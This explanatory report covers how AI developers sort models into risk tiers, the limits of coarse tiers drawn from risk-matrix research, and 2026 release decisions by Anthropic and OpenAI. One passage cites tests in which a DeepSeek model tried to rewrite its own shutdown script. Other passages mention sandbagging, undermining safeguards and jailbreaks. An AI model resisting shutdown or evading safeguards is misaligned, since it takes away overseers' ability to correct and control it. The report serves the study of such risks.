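# Ranking AI models within the same risk tier for release decisions

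## How do safety frameworks sort models into risk tiers?

A safety framework is a policy that an AI developer publishes on how it assesses severe risks from its models and what it must do before developing or releasing them. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares twelve such policies, including those of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. METR is a non-profit organisation that tests AI models. Severe risks are risks of large-scale harm, such as attacks on power grids, chemical or biological weapons, or AI systems that people can no longer control. They do not include ordinary product faults.

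Each developer sorts models into a few risk tiers, usually defined by what a model can do in one risk area, such as cyberattacks. OpenAI's scale has two tiers, High and Critical. The Chinese developer DeepSeek introduced a three-tier scale in December 2026. Developers attach required safeguards to each tier, so a model's tier largely determines how they may release it. But with so few tiers, many models end up in the same one, and a developer still has to decide which of them to release, to whom and on what terms. Whether anyone can order those models by risk depends first on how tiers are defined and assigned.

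A model moves up a tier when it reaches a capability threshold, which is a set level of dangerous ability. Safeguards are measures that reduce the chance of harm. Some are built into the model, such as training it to refuse certain requests. Others are applied around it, including filters on what users send and receive, monitoring, limits on who gets access, and protection of the model's weights. The weights are the numbers set during training, and anyone who obtains a copy can run the model without the developer's filters.

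Residual risk is the risk that remains once safeguards are in place, and it can differ a good deal for the same model depending on the safeguards. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) cites tests by Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation, in which a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script 40% of the time without the provider's guardrails and 12% of the time with the provider's filters on. The model's weights were the same in both cases. These test results don't measure the rate of harm in the world.

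### From a risk area to a required safeguard

OpenAI's handling of cyber risk is a good example because the company has published the full text of its two thresholds and has applied both.

A framework first sets out which risk areas it covers. OpenAI tracks a risk if it is plausible, measurable, severe, "net new" and "instantaneous or irremediable", according to *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025). Three areas meet these criteria, namely biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (AI that speeds up AI research). A separate list of Research Categories covers areas that could lead to severe harm but do not yet meet the criteria, including long-range autonomy, autonomous replication, sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) and undermining safeguards.

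A model has no tier for a risk that its developer does not rate, and developers rate different risks. DeepSeek rates loss of control as its own area, whereas OpenAI puts most of what that term covers on its research list, where the High and Critical thresholds do not apply. DeepSeek also rates harmful manipulation, while OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework in April 2025 and handles it through usage rules and investigations of misuse.

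For each area, the developer then needs a threat model that describes who might cause the harm, by what steps, and at which step an AI model would make the difference. The Decoder's *OpenAI's upcoming Codex update will hit the company's "High" cybersecurity risk level* reproduces OpenAI's reasoning for cybersecurity. At the High level, OpenAI worries that a model could upset the balance between attack and defence by removing bottlenecks that limit how many attacks malicious actors can mount today, even if the attacks were of familiar kinds. At the Critical level, it worries about new kinds of attack, which are scarce and hard to predict. A single actor with a model at this level might strike military or industrial systems, or OpenAI's own infrastructure.

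The thresholds express this reasoning in terms of what a model can do. A model is High in cyber if it removes those bottlenecks by automating either whole operations against "reasonably hardened" targets or the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities that matter in practice. It is Critical if, equipped with tools, it can find and develop working zero-day exploits (attacks on previously unknown flaws) of every severity in many hardened, critical systems without human intervention. It is also Critical if it can devise and carry out a novel attack on a hardened target given only a broadly stated goal. OpenAI doesn't quantify "many" or "reasonably hardened", so applying the thresholds requires judgment.

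Evaluations supply the evidence for that judgement. OpenAI runs automated tests, which can keep up with frequent new versions, and slower expert studies, which serve partly to check whether the automated tests measure the right things. The results depend heavily on elicitation, meaning the prompting, tools, computing time and fine-tuning that testers use to bring out a model's full ability. A model may score low because it is weak or because testers did too little to elicit its ability, and they cannot tell which from the score alone.

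A named body then weighs the results. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group, a team of internal safety leaders, reviews a Capabilities Report on whether the model has crossed a threshold and a Safeguards Report on how well the protections work. It assesses the residual risk and recommends whether to deploy the model, test it further or strengthen the safeguards. The company's leadership then decides. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes a safety review before a model moves from research to employee use, and another before it moves to outside users, with possible oversight by a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. DeepSeek gives this role to an ethics committee of at least seven members and, ChinaTechNews reports, keeps the teams that evaluate models separate from those that manage releases.

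Finally, the tier determines the required safeguards. For a model at High in cyber, OpenAI must have security controls that meet a set standard. It must also have protections against misuse before it offers the model to outsiders, and protections against misalignment, where a model acts against its developer's intentions, before it uses the model internally on a large scale. At Critical, the safeguards must be sufficient during development, since such a model could do damage before release. Those safeguards were undecided at first, and *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the April 2025 text, objected that OpenAI had not yet figured out its response to Critical capabilities.

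OpenAI assigns a model's risk tier based on what the model can do, however good its safeguards are. It decides separately whether to deploy the model, based on the risk that remains after accounting for safeguards.

### The tiers at five developers

OpenAI's first framework, published in 2023, had four risk levels from Low to Critical, and OpenAI scored each model both before and after safeguards. Under those rules, it would release nothing above "medium risk" (Fortune, 2025). Since April 2025, OpenAI may release a model rated High if its safeguards are good enough. Because a High rating now sets requirements for release instead of blocking it, comparing an OpenAI label from 2024 with one from 2026 is risky.

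The other developers differ from OpenAI and from one another in what they put into a tier. The policies change often, so the table gives the date of each wording.

| Developer and document | Tiers | What defines them | What they trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework, version 2 (April 2025) | High, Critical | High: could amplify existing pathways to severe harm. Critical: could open unprecedented new ones | High: sufficient safeguards before deployment. Critical: also during development |
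| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy 3.0 (February 2026) | Separate thresholds for each threat, among them CB-1 and CB-2 | CB-1: significant help with known types of chemical or biological weapon. CB-2: significant help with novel ones | Stronger safeguards, with the case for them in Risk Reports |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework 3.0 (September 2025) | Critical capability levels, set for each area | Ability at which a model without mitigations could pose a heightened risk of severe harm | Protection of the weights and deployment safeguards in proportion to the risk |
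| Meta, Frontier AI Framework (February 2025) | Moderate, High, Critical | How far the model would help someone carry out a defined catastrophic scenario | Moderate: release with suitable safeguards. High: no release until the risk falls to Moderate. Critical: development stops |
| DeepSeek, Systemic Risk Management Policy (December 2026) | L1, L2, L3 | Ability compared with the strongest open-weight model and the leading closed models | L1: standard procedures. L2: further analysis, mitigation and approval. L3: weights stay closed unless a safety margin is shown |

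OpenAI's entry may soon be out of date. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is dated 15 April 2025, and in August 2026 the company said it was rewriting the document as its models approached or crossed the old thresholds, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. A few weeks later, OpenAI still applied the existing Critical threshold to a model called Astra.

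Anthropic's thresholds are closest in kind to OpenAI's. Earlier versions of Anthropic's policy tied each threshold to a numbered AI Safety Level, a package of protections, and many older comparisons still use those numbers. The labels CB-1 and CB-2 refer to threats instead, and they differ by the novelty of the weapon, much as OpenAI separates High from Critical in cyber by the novelty of the attack. The two companies' labels are not equivalent, however, because they come from different threat models and tests.

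At Google DeepMind, reaching a critical capability level mainly triggers an assessment. *DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3 for AI Risks*, an unofficial summary, divides the response into security for the weights and safeguards on deployment. The company justifies the deployment safeguards in a safety case, a structured argument that the risk is acceptable. The safety case covers refusal rates, how likely users are to get round the protections, the scale of deployment and past misuse. Small or private deployments count as less risky. The framework therefore allows two models at the same level to be released on different terms.

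On Meta's 2025 scale, safeguards can lower a model's tier. A model rated High stays inside the company until mitigation reduces its risk to Moderate. The tier at release therefore reflects residual risk, whereas OpenAI's tier reflects ability. As a result, a model rated High can go on general release under OpenAI's framework but not under Meta's.

DeepSeek's tiers differ most from the others because they are relative. The company compares each candidate with the strongest open-weight model, which anyone can download, and with the leading closed models, which users can access only through their developers' services. A model is L1 if it falls below the strongest open-weight model, L2 if it matches or surpasses that model but falls short of the leading closed models, and L3 if it reaches the closed models' level. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model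 weights* (2026) and Inc. Russia both describe the same three-part structure.

A model's tier at DeepSeek mainly affects the publication of its weights. The company can put an L1 model online and release its weights under standard procedures. For L2, it carries out a red-line analysis, which checks the model against limits the company regards as intolerable, puts mitigations in place, tests the model without guardrails, considers a phased release and obtains the ethics committee's approval. For L3, it may publish the weights only with documented evidence of a sufficient margin below the red lines. Exame's *IA chinesa pode barrar o download de suas tecnologias mais avançadas* (2026) explains that margin as the distance between the risk left after protective measures and the limit the company considers unacceptable. According to Inc. Russia, if DeepSeek cannot show this margin, it can postpone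 the release, substitute another version or restrict particular capabilities. Access through the website or the programming interface needs its own approval, so a model may be approved for only one channel.

On a relative scale, a model's tier can change even when the model does not. Suppose a DeepSeek model surpasses every open-weight model in cyber in December and is rated L2. If another company releases a stronger open-weight model in March, the December model would be L1 if rated again. The scale is built this way to reflect marginal risk, since a release adds little if attackers can already download something better. But this reasoning holds only while the risk from models already available is tolerable. The red lines are fixed limits and could catch a general rise in risk, but in ChinaTechNews' account the red-line analysis begins at L2, so a model that trails a dangerous open-weight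 leader would go through under the standard procedure. DeepSeek also relies on expert judgement instead of numerical limits, which leaves outsiders little to check.

### A model has a profile of tiers

OpenAI assigns a model a tier separately in each of its three tracked areas, and DeepSeek does the same in each of its four. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, in February 2026, it treated the model as High in cybersecurity and biology but not in AI self-improvement. The common phrase "a High model" is therefore shorthand, because two models can share a tier in one area and differ in the others.

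ChinaTechNews reports that DeepSeek rates models by area because a model behind the frontier on average may still lead in a single dangerous ability. Separate ratings show that lead, which an overall benchmark rank would hide, and let the developer target its safeguards. For instance, it could require identity checks for cyber requests without changing how it handles chemistry requests.

This kind of targeting works while the developer runs the model. It works much less well for open weights, because a company cannot release the weights for chemistry and withhold them for cyber. An L3 rating in any of the four areas triggers DeepSeek's strictest rule for the whole download, even if the other three ratings are lower.

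### Placement when the evidence falls short

Evaluations often do not show whether a model has crossed a threshold. Developers have responded with precautionary placement, which means treating a model as if it were in the higher tier when they cannot rule out that it belongs there.

In July 2025, OpenAI applied its High safeguards for biology to ChatGPT agent, a system that browses the web and carries out tasks on its own computer. A model meets the High threshold in biology if it could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, and OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that ChatGPT agent could. In January 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that coming updates to the Codex line would reach High in cybersecurity for the first time, as The Decoder reported. The company's formal position was more guarded when it released GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February. It said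 it was treating the model as High as a precaution, without definitive evidence that the model met the threshold.

The argument for this practice is that placing a model too low is a worse error than placing it too high. If a developer places a model too high, some legitimate users face unnecessary refusals and checks. If it places the model too low, a dangerous ability is released without the protections meant for it, and a model with open weights can't be recalled. It is also harder to show that an ability is absent than that it is present, because a better prompt or tool might always bring it out. Waiting for proof that a model is dangerous before placing it in a higher tier would therefore make the worse error more likely.

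However, a precautionary label partly reflects the developer's uncertainty, so a model can carry one even if further testing would show that it is below the threshold. The label may also weaken the incentive to find out, because a company that has already put the safeguards in place gains little from an expensive study of whether the model needed them.

A company can say it "cannot rule out" that a model has reached a risk tier without placing the model in that tier. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, used the phrase about Astra and the Critical level, based on internal evaluations over a few days and expert assessments. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) pointed out that this assessment was preliminary and that OpenAI had not classified Astra as Critical. OpenAI still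 tightened its controls beyond what Astra's official tier required, and paused any work on the model that did not meet them. On 1 September, after further evaluations, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* stated that Astra met the Critical threshold, making it the first model the company had designated at that level.

### What the EU Code of Practice requires of a tier

Developers wrote the first frameworks voluntarily and could define tiers as they pleased. The European Union has since set some conditions through its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary tool that providers can use to meet their obligations under the AI Act. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* is the part of the Code that covers the most advanced models. The chairs who led the drafting assumed it would apply to about 5 to 15 companies.

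A company that signs must have a framework. Under Measure 1.1, the framework must describe and justify the company's tiers and outline the safeguards it would need at each. Unusually, the company must also estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached. It may give the estimate as a range of dates or a probability distribution, with the assumptions behind it.

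Measure 4.1 governs the tiers themselves. The company defines them for each systemic risk it has identified, and they have to meet several conditions:

- They rest on what the model can do. A company may add other measures, including propensities, that is, how readily a model behaves in a certain way as distinct from whether it is able to.
- They are measurable.
- At least one tier lies beyond what the model has reached.

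The company then applies the tiers with a safety margin to determine whether the risk is acceptable. The margin has to allow for abilities that improve after the assessment, tests that failed to reveal everything the model can do, and safeguards that users may bypass. If the risk is not acceptable, the company adds safeguards and assesses the model again from the start.

A safety margin serves much the same purpose as precautionary placement, in which the developer puts a model in the higher tier when in doubt. With a margin, the developer instead sets the threshold below the capability level it is concerned about, so that a model triggers the response early. Google DeepMind's framework uses a version of this method in its alert thresholds, which are test results that call for a response before a model reaches the critical level. If the developer commits to a margin in advance, outsiders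 can inspect it more easily than precautionary placement, which the developer decides case by case.

It is less clear how well existing tiers meet these conditions. Phrases like "reasonably hardened" may not count as measurable, though a company can reply that its tests define the phrase precisely. The condition that there be a tier the model has not reached is harder for OpenAI to meet. Critical, the tier above High, is the highest in its Preparedness Framework, and Astra has been at Critical in cyber since 1 September 2026, so the framework has no higher cyber tier for the model to fall short of.

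OpenAI addresses the Code in a second document, its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers harmful manipulation and loss of control as well as cyber and weapons risks. This document overlaps with the Preparedness Framework but may define catastrophic risk differently. OpenAI calls the Preparedness Framework the foundation for both its legal compliance and its practices that go beyond what the law requires. The problem in the older scale therefore doesn't prove a breach of the Code. But until the rewrite adds a tier, every future OpenAI model that meets the Critical cyber threshold will join Astra in a class with no upper limit.

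## What does sharing a tier tell us about two models?

When a developer places a model in a risk tier, it judges that the model has passed one threshold but has not reached the next. The placement doesn't specify where the model lies between them.

Two models in the same tier can pose very different levels of risk. Suppose a tier covers every model that would raise the yearly chance of a given disaster by 0.1 to 10 percentage points if the developer released it without protection. Model A would add 0.2 points and model B would add 9, so both belong to the tier, although B adds 45 times as much risk. If nothing else could cause the disaster and each year were independent of the others, the chance of it happening within ten years would be about 2% with A and about 61% with B.

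Model C would add 0.09 points, so it falls in the tier below. Someone who saw only the labels would group A with B rather than C, even though A is 0.11 points from C and 8.8 points from B. Real tiers are harder to interpret than this one because the five developers compared above define theirs in words, mostly by what a model can do, and don't attach a probability of disaster. The highest tier has no upper threshold, so two models in it can be any distance apart.

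Precautionary placement widens the interval at the lower end. Suppose tests show only that C's added risk is between 0.03 and 0.3 points. The developer cannot rule out that C exceeds the 0.1 threshold, so it treats C as a higher-tier model. If the true figure is 0.09, the tier now holds two models, B and C, whose added risk differs 100-fold, and C never met the threshold. Outsiders can allow for this only if the developer says which placements are precautionary, as OpenAI did for ChatGPT agent and GPT-5.3-Codex. Tests that miss an ability cause the opposite error, leaving a model in too low a tier.

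### Cox's results on risk matrices

Risk analysts have studied a similar loss of information in the risk matrix, a table that combines ratings of a hazard's probability or frequency and its severity. Each cell gives a priority such as low, medium or high. In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), Louis Anthony Cox compared these priorities with a numerical measure of risk, usually probability multiplied by severity, and found that the two often disagree.

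Cox's term "range compression" means that very different risks can receive the same rating. This can happen whenever someone sorts a continuous quantity into a few classes. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices* gives a typical size for the effect, with risk varying by a factor of 100 within a single cell if neighbouring bands on each axis differ by a factor of ten. It therefore calls the matrix a coarse tool that shows large differences but "does not address fine detail".

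Cox also found that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small share of randomly chosen pairs of hazards (for example, less than 10%). The share depends on the layout of the matrix and on how the hazards are spread across it. Eight to Late's *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009), a step-by-step explanation of the paper, assumes that probability and severity are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1.

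Dividing each axis at 0.5 makes four equal cells, with one rated low, one high and two medium. Any hazard in the high cell has a risk of at least 0.25, and any hazard in the low cell has a risk of at most 0.25, so the matrix always puts such a pair in the right order. The probability of drawing such a pair at random is 2 × ¼ × ¼, or 12.5%. In another 37.5% of pairs, both hazards have the same rating, so using the ratings to pick the riskier one is no better than chance. In the remaining 50%, one hazard is medium and the other is low or high. The ratings order these pairs correctly more often than not, but you can't tell from the ratings alone which pairs are in the wrong order.

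The shape of the cells causes those errors. Hazards with the same risk lie on a curve that slopes downwards, because the more severe ones must be less probable. The edges of the cells are horizontal and vertical, so they cannot follow the curve. A hazard with a probability of 0.45 and a severity of 0.45 has a risk of about 0.2 and is rated low, while one with a probability of 0.1 and a severity of 0.6 has a risk of 0.06 but is rated medium.

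Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, repeats an example from Cox that uses a matrix from a United States military standard. One fuel leak spills an ounce five times an hour, and another spills ten pounds once a week. Both arguably earn the top frequency rating, so the second leak gets the higher risk rating because each of its spills is larger. Over a week, however, the first leak releases 52.5 pounds of fuel and the second releases ten.

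The errors can become systematic when probability and severity are negatively correlated, meaning that more severe hazards are rarer. Cox demonstrated this with a two-by-two matrix in which frequency equals a constant minus severity. If the constant is 0.75, every hazard in the low cell has a risk of at least 0.125 and every hazard in the medium cells has a risk of at most 0.125. Cox calls matrices "worse than useless" in such cases, because someone who trusted the ratings would put practically every low–medium pair in the wrong order, whereas a coin toss would get half of them right.

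That rule is an extreme assumption, but Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, point out that some negative correlation between frequency and severity is common, because organisations work hardest to make the most serious hazards rare. They tested the result on twelve infections that blood transfusions can transmit, using Canadian data from 1987 to 1996, and found a correlation of −0.81. The low category showed clear range compression, with risks from 0.003 to 3, a 1,000-fold range. But every infection rated medium carried more risk than those rated low. They found reversals only after adding four artificial hazards, generated from a curve fitted to the real data. Two of these, with estimated risks of 0.21 and 0.5, were rated medium, while a real virus with an estimated risk of 10 was rated low. Reversals are therefore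 a real theoretical problem, but this study gives little reason to think they are frequent.

### Which results apply to capability tiers?

Range compression applies fully to capability tiers, which also divide a continuous quantity into a few classes. The 10% figure does not carry over, because it depends on a table with two axes and on hazards chosen at random. Developers' models are not a random sample, since they cluster near the frontier and therefore often fall in the same tier. If nine of a company's ten models were High in cyber, 36 of the 45 pairs would share a tier, and the labels would rank only the other nine pairs.

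For those nine pairs, a capability scale can do better than a matrix. If the scale measures a single ability and the tests are accurate, a model above the threshold always has more of that ability than a model below it. No curve cuts across the cells, so the reversals Cox described cannot occur. Eight to Late shows that a matrix needs at least three colours for every hazard in the top category to outrank every hazard in the bottom one, but a single scale needs only one threshold, so OpenAI's use of only two tiers is not a flaw in this respect.

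This advantage exists only when there is one ability to measure, but OpenAI's High threshold in cyber describes two: automating whole operations and automating work on vulnerabilities. Two High models may have qualified through different abilities, in which case neither is simply more capable than the other. A model that falls just short of High on both abilities might also be more dangerous than a High model that barely qualifies on one and is weak on the other. This would be the kind of reversal Cox found with probability and severity.

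Reversals can also return when someone reads a capability tier as a rating of risk. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) calls capability an imperfect proxy for risk, which depends on both the likelihood of harm and its impact. Safety frameworks require stronger safeguards for more capable models, and if those safeguards work, the models that could do the most damage may be among the least likely to do it. Cox's matrices performed worst under this kind of negative correlation between likelihood and impact. Residual risk depends on how well the safeguards work, so a higher capability tier is not proof of either higher or lower residual risk.

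Krisper raises a different limit. Ordered labels support comparisons of higher and lower, but not sums, averages or ratios. Critical is above High but not twice High, even if we number High as 1 and Critical as 2. A model's tiers across cyber, biology and AI self-improvement therefore can't be added into a total. If one model is High only in cyber and another only in biology, the labels don't rank either model above the other.

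People may also pay too much attention to the boundaries between tiers. The Winton Centre, a Cambridge group that studied how people understand risk, asked members of the public to use a matrix to say which of two risks was numerically worse. They got 7 of 18 comparisons right. In further studies, people were biased towards moving a risk into a cell of a different colour, and highly numerate people were the most likely to do this. If developers think the same way, they may put effort into the wrong model. Reducing B's added risk from 9 points to 1, for example by removing dangerous material from its training data, would leave its tier unchanged. Reducing another model's added risk from 0.11 points to 0.09 would move it down a tier, though the reduction would be one four-hundredth as large.

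### Are coarse tiers worth keeping?

One reason to use a few broad tiers is that they let a company commit to protections in advance. Before it builds a High model, the company can decide and publish what protections every such model must have, which would be hard to do for every value of a continuous score. Broad tiers also leave less to negotiate when a product team wants to launch, because the only question is whether the model has crossed a threshold the company set earlier.

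Another argument for coarse tiers is that they do not imply more precision than the evidence supports. Raman and colleagues note that estimates of rare or novel catastrophes rest on debatable assumptions and tend to give a very broad plausible range when developers want a clear line. They argue for "good, not perfect" thresholds with a margin of safety. *A review of qualitative risk assessment in animal health* finds a similar tradeoff in that field, where more categories can give finer resolution but can also make the final estimate less accurate when data are limited or uncertainty is high.

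Suppose that each estimate for the invented models could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction. A's added risk would then lie between 0.02 and 2 points and B's between 0.9 and 90. These ranges overlap a little, so even a 45-fold gap would not quite establish which model adds more risk, and a ranking of models that differed by 20% would be meaningless. But C's range would be 0.009 to 0.9, which overlaps heavily with A's, and the tiers still put C below A. A coarse scale therefore doesn't avoid false precision altogether, because it separates models sharply at the threshold, where the evidence may not support any distinction. It also ignores all differences within a tier, including some that the evidence would support.

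Sharp lines between tiers also make borderline cases matter more. In car safety, Krisper notes, lowering one score in a borderline case can move a component from the strictest class to the next, which halves the development effort. The scores are open to interpretation. One level of exposure to a hazard covers situations that arise "a few times a year" for most drivers, and the next covers those that arise once a month or more for an average driver, with no stated boundary between them. An engineer who wants the less demanding class can therefore argue for it. Coarse tiers lead to fewer such arguments, but each one matters more, and the developer can resist them only if the threshold is exact.

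Reviews of safety frameworks suggest that most thresholds are not defined in measurable terms. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from established practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Every company scored below 25% on defining its risk tolerance, the maximum risk it will accept. Thresholds often relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without any measurable condition, whether in numbers or in words.

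The same review weakens the argument from commitment. The companies tended to promise to develop safeguards instead of specifying them in advance, and most used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" about major steps such as pausing development. Vague wording can also make the law harder to enforce. California's SB-53 allows fines of up to $1 million each time a large developer violates its own framework, but Stelling and colleagues say it is still unclear what counts as a violation.

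These scores measure written commitments, and a company may do more or less than it has written. The paper also acknowledges that low scores may be natural in so young a field. Some frameworks have changed since, including Anthropic's in February 2026. Still, much of the vagueness was avoidable at the time, because a company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, three times the median.

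A tier can be coarse without being vague, so the reasons for using coarse tiers do not justify vague ones. The hypothetical tier of 0.1 to 10 points, for example, is very coarse but has exact limits. A threshold described in words can also be exact if it specifies which targets, tools and success rate count. *The principles and methods behind EFSA's Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis*, which explains the European Food Safety Authority's methods, similarly says that matrices should make assessments more consistent and transparent, but that their levels need unambiguous and preferably quantitative definitions to be useful.

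Krisper would replace ordered classes with ranges and probability distributions, which show the uncertainty. These would separate models that differ within a tier and show when models in different tiers are close. For AI, however, the inputs would be largely expert judgement, because there is no record of AI-caused catastrophes to count, and a distribution built on guesses can look more rigorous than it is. Vatanpour and colleagues more modestly suggest that a risk matrix should inform a decision but not determine it, and the same rule suits tiers. A developer can keep a coarse tier as the trigger for its safeguards and publish the test results that show roughly where in the tier a model lies.

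### Equal risk, equal safeguards and equal treatment

Two models in the same tier need the same minimum safeguards. People who say that two models are "both High" may instead mean that they are equally risky or that they deserve the same release decision, but the shared tier doesn't establish either claim.

Two models in the same tier can pose different risks, as A and B show. This is true even if the models have identical abilities, because one may have better safeguards or fewer users.

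The claim about safeguards follows because the developer has attached those requirements to the tier. It holds for models in the same risk area under the same version of the same framework, but not between companies, because OpenAI and Meta define High differently. The shared requirement is also only a minimum. OpenAI requires sufficient safeguards, and safeguards that are sufficient for model A may not be sufficient for model B.

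Sharing a tier is not enough to justify the same release decision for two models. Wall (2011), in *The Trouble With Risk Matrices*, argues that a decision depends on how much the decision maker wants to avoid a loss, as well as on the loss's probability and size. In Wall's worked example, a decision maker compares the possible costs of earthquakes over 20 years with a reference level. If the reference level is 20, the decision maker finds a significant risk and looks for ways to reduce it. If it is above about 27.8, the decision maker finds no significant risk in the same forecast. Developers likewise have to weigh a model's risk against the benefits of releasing it, and two equally risky models may differ greatly in what they offer users.

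Release decisions can also depend on one another. Cox (2009), in *What's Wrong with Hazard-Ranking Systems?*, shows that working down a priority list can fail to select the best set of risk-reducing measures when their effects are uncertain and correlated. The same may be true of decisions to withhold models. If models A and B would help the same attackers with the same task, withholding A achieves little once B is public, but withholding both might achieve a great deal. A developer that considered each model separately could miss this, even if it knew each model's exact risk.

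## What have developers done when the tier did not settle the release?

In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI made several release decisions that their risk tiers did not determine. Anthropic withheld one model that its framework allowed it to sell, and released another in two versions with different safeguards. OpenAI released a model at its highest cyber tier, then shelved the successor because of its behavior. Most of the evidence comes from system cards, where developers report a new model's tests and safeguards.

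### A restriction the framework did not require

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, its most capable model at the time, but did not release it to the public, citing the model's large increase in capabilities. Instead, it offered the model to selected partners for defensive cybersecurity work under the name Project Glasswing.

Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), did not require this decision, according to the model's system card. The policy did require Anthropic to analyze the model's risks. Anthropic regularly publishes Risk Reports on its models, and if it releases a model "significantly more capable" than those in the last report, it must discuss how the new model changes the report's conclusions. Anthropic accepted that Mythos Preview met this description. A critical post, *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos*,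 argues that the company missed the deadline for that discussion. The dispute is about when Anthropic had to publish, not who could use the model.

The RSP's scope helps explain the gap. In its later system cards, Anthropic assesses chemical and biological weapons, misalignment and automated research under the RSP, but reports cyber tests in a separate chapter. A jump in cyber ability can therefore alarm the company without moving the model into a tier that restricts its release.

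A critic could fairly say that the framework didn't cover the danger that worried Anthropic most. A defender could reply that the framework sets a minimum and that Anthropic chose to do more, but a company can lift a voluntary restriction at any time without breaking its own rules.

### One model with two sets of safeguards

Two months later, Anthropic released a stronger model in two configurations. Claude Fable 5 was for general use and had safeguards that blocked high-risk tasks in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Claude Mythos 5 was the same model with the relevant safeguards lifted, and Anthropic offered it only to a small number of trusted partners, starting with those in Project Glasswing.

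Anthropic repeated the arrangement on 1 September with Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. According to their *System Card* (2026), vetted individuals and organisations can apply for direct access to Mythos 5.1. The model also powers Claude Security, which is open to all of Anthropic's enterprise customers, so many firms benefit from its abilities without using it directly.

Anthropic ran its tier assessments on Mythos 5.1, a less restricted configuration of the same underlying model as Fable 5.1. It judged, with some uncertainty, that the model had reached CB-1 (significant help with known chemical or biological weapons) but not CB-2 (help with novel ones). That rating applies equally to both configurations, so a tier based on capability cannot separate them. They differ in who gets access and in what is blocked by classifiers, which are separate AI models that screen the traffic between users and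 the main model.

Anthropic also gave Fable 5.1's classifiers a wider safety margin because the model was better at cyber tasks than its predecessor, accepting that they would block some harmless requests. The classifiers still produced fewer false alarms than Fable 5's had at launch. Anthropic reported no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak, its most serious rating for techniques that get around the safeguards.

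Fable 5.1 is safer than Mythos 5.1 for a single user making a single request, but not necessarily across all users. Suppose that 1,000 vetted people use Mythos 5.1, each with a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of causing serious harm with it, and that 10 million people use Fable 5.1, whose filters reduce each person's chance to one in a billion. Each configuration would then average 0.01 serious incidents a year. These numbers are invented, and Anthropic has not published real ones, so the case shows that a developer can release two configurations in the same tier on different terms, but not which configuration carries more residual risk.

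### Ranking a new model below an older one

Anthropic came closest to ranking models within a tier when it released Claude Opus 5 on 24 July. It treated both Opus 5 and Mythos 5 as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 reports that the model roughly matched Mythos 5 on automated biology tests and slightly beat it on some. Anthropic still concluded that Opus 5 was the weaker of the two for developing novel weapons.

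The main evidence was a small experiment in protein design, a harmless task that calls for some of the same skills. Each model had 24 hours and $10,000 to plan and run a project on its own, designing 30 proteins that would bind to GDF-8, a protein that regulates muscle, but not to the nearly identical GDF-11. Mythos 5 delivered all 30 designs, ranked and checked. Anthropic ran an early version of Opus 5 twice, at different effort settings. One run produced 17 unranked designs after the model stopped trying to distinguish the two proteins. The other produced nothing, and the model stopped responding for the last eight hours. In both runs, the model got stuck checking its own work.

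On this basis, Anthropic judged that Opus 5 posed no more chemical and biological risk than Mythos 5. It gave Opus 5 the same level of protection as the older, weaker Opus 4.8, rather than the expanded biological safeguards it had applied to Fable 5. The protections still included real-time classifiers, controls on who could get exemptions, rewards for people who reported jailbreaks, and security against theft of the weights.

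Three runs are weak evidence for such a decision, and Anthropic acknowledged that it had not repeated the experiment at scale. A skilled user might also correct the endless self-checking with better instructions or by stepping in, so the runs may reflect elicitation more than ability. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 5*, asked why Fable needed stricter biology classifiers if Opus 5 did not. He also observed that Opus 5 was faster and half the price, and said that carrying over Mythos 5's result made sense only if those differences did not matter.

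The ranking also affected the testing. Because Anthropic had concluded that Opus 5 did not advance the frontier beyond Mythos 5, it ran only automated biology evaluations in its formal assessment. It left out expert red-teaming, in which specialists try to get dangerous help from the model, and trials that measure how much a model helps people. Those were among the best tests for checking whether the ranking was right.

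Opus 5's lower rank led to lighter safeguards in biology, but only slightly lighter ones in cyber. Anthropic judged Opus 5 weaker than Mythos 5 in cyber too, especially at exploiting vulnerabilities, yet gave it almost the same cyber safeguards as Fable 5. The one difference was that Opus 5 users could search for vulnerabilities in source code, which helps programmers secure their own software. Anthropic still blocked searches in compiled programs, which it considers more typical of attackers.

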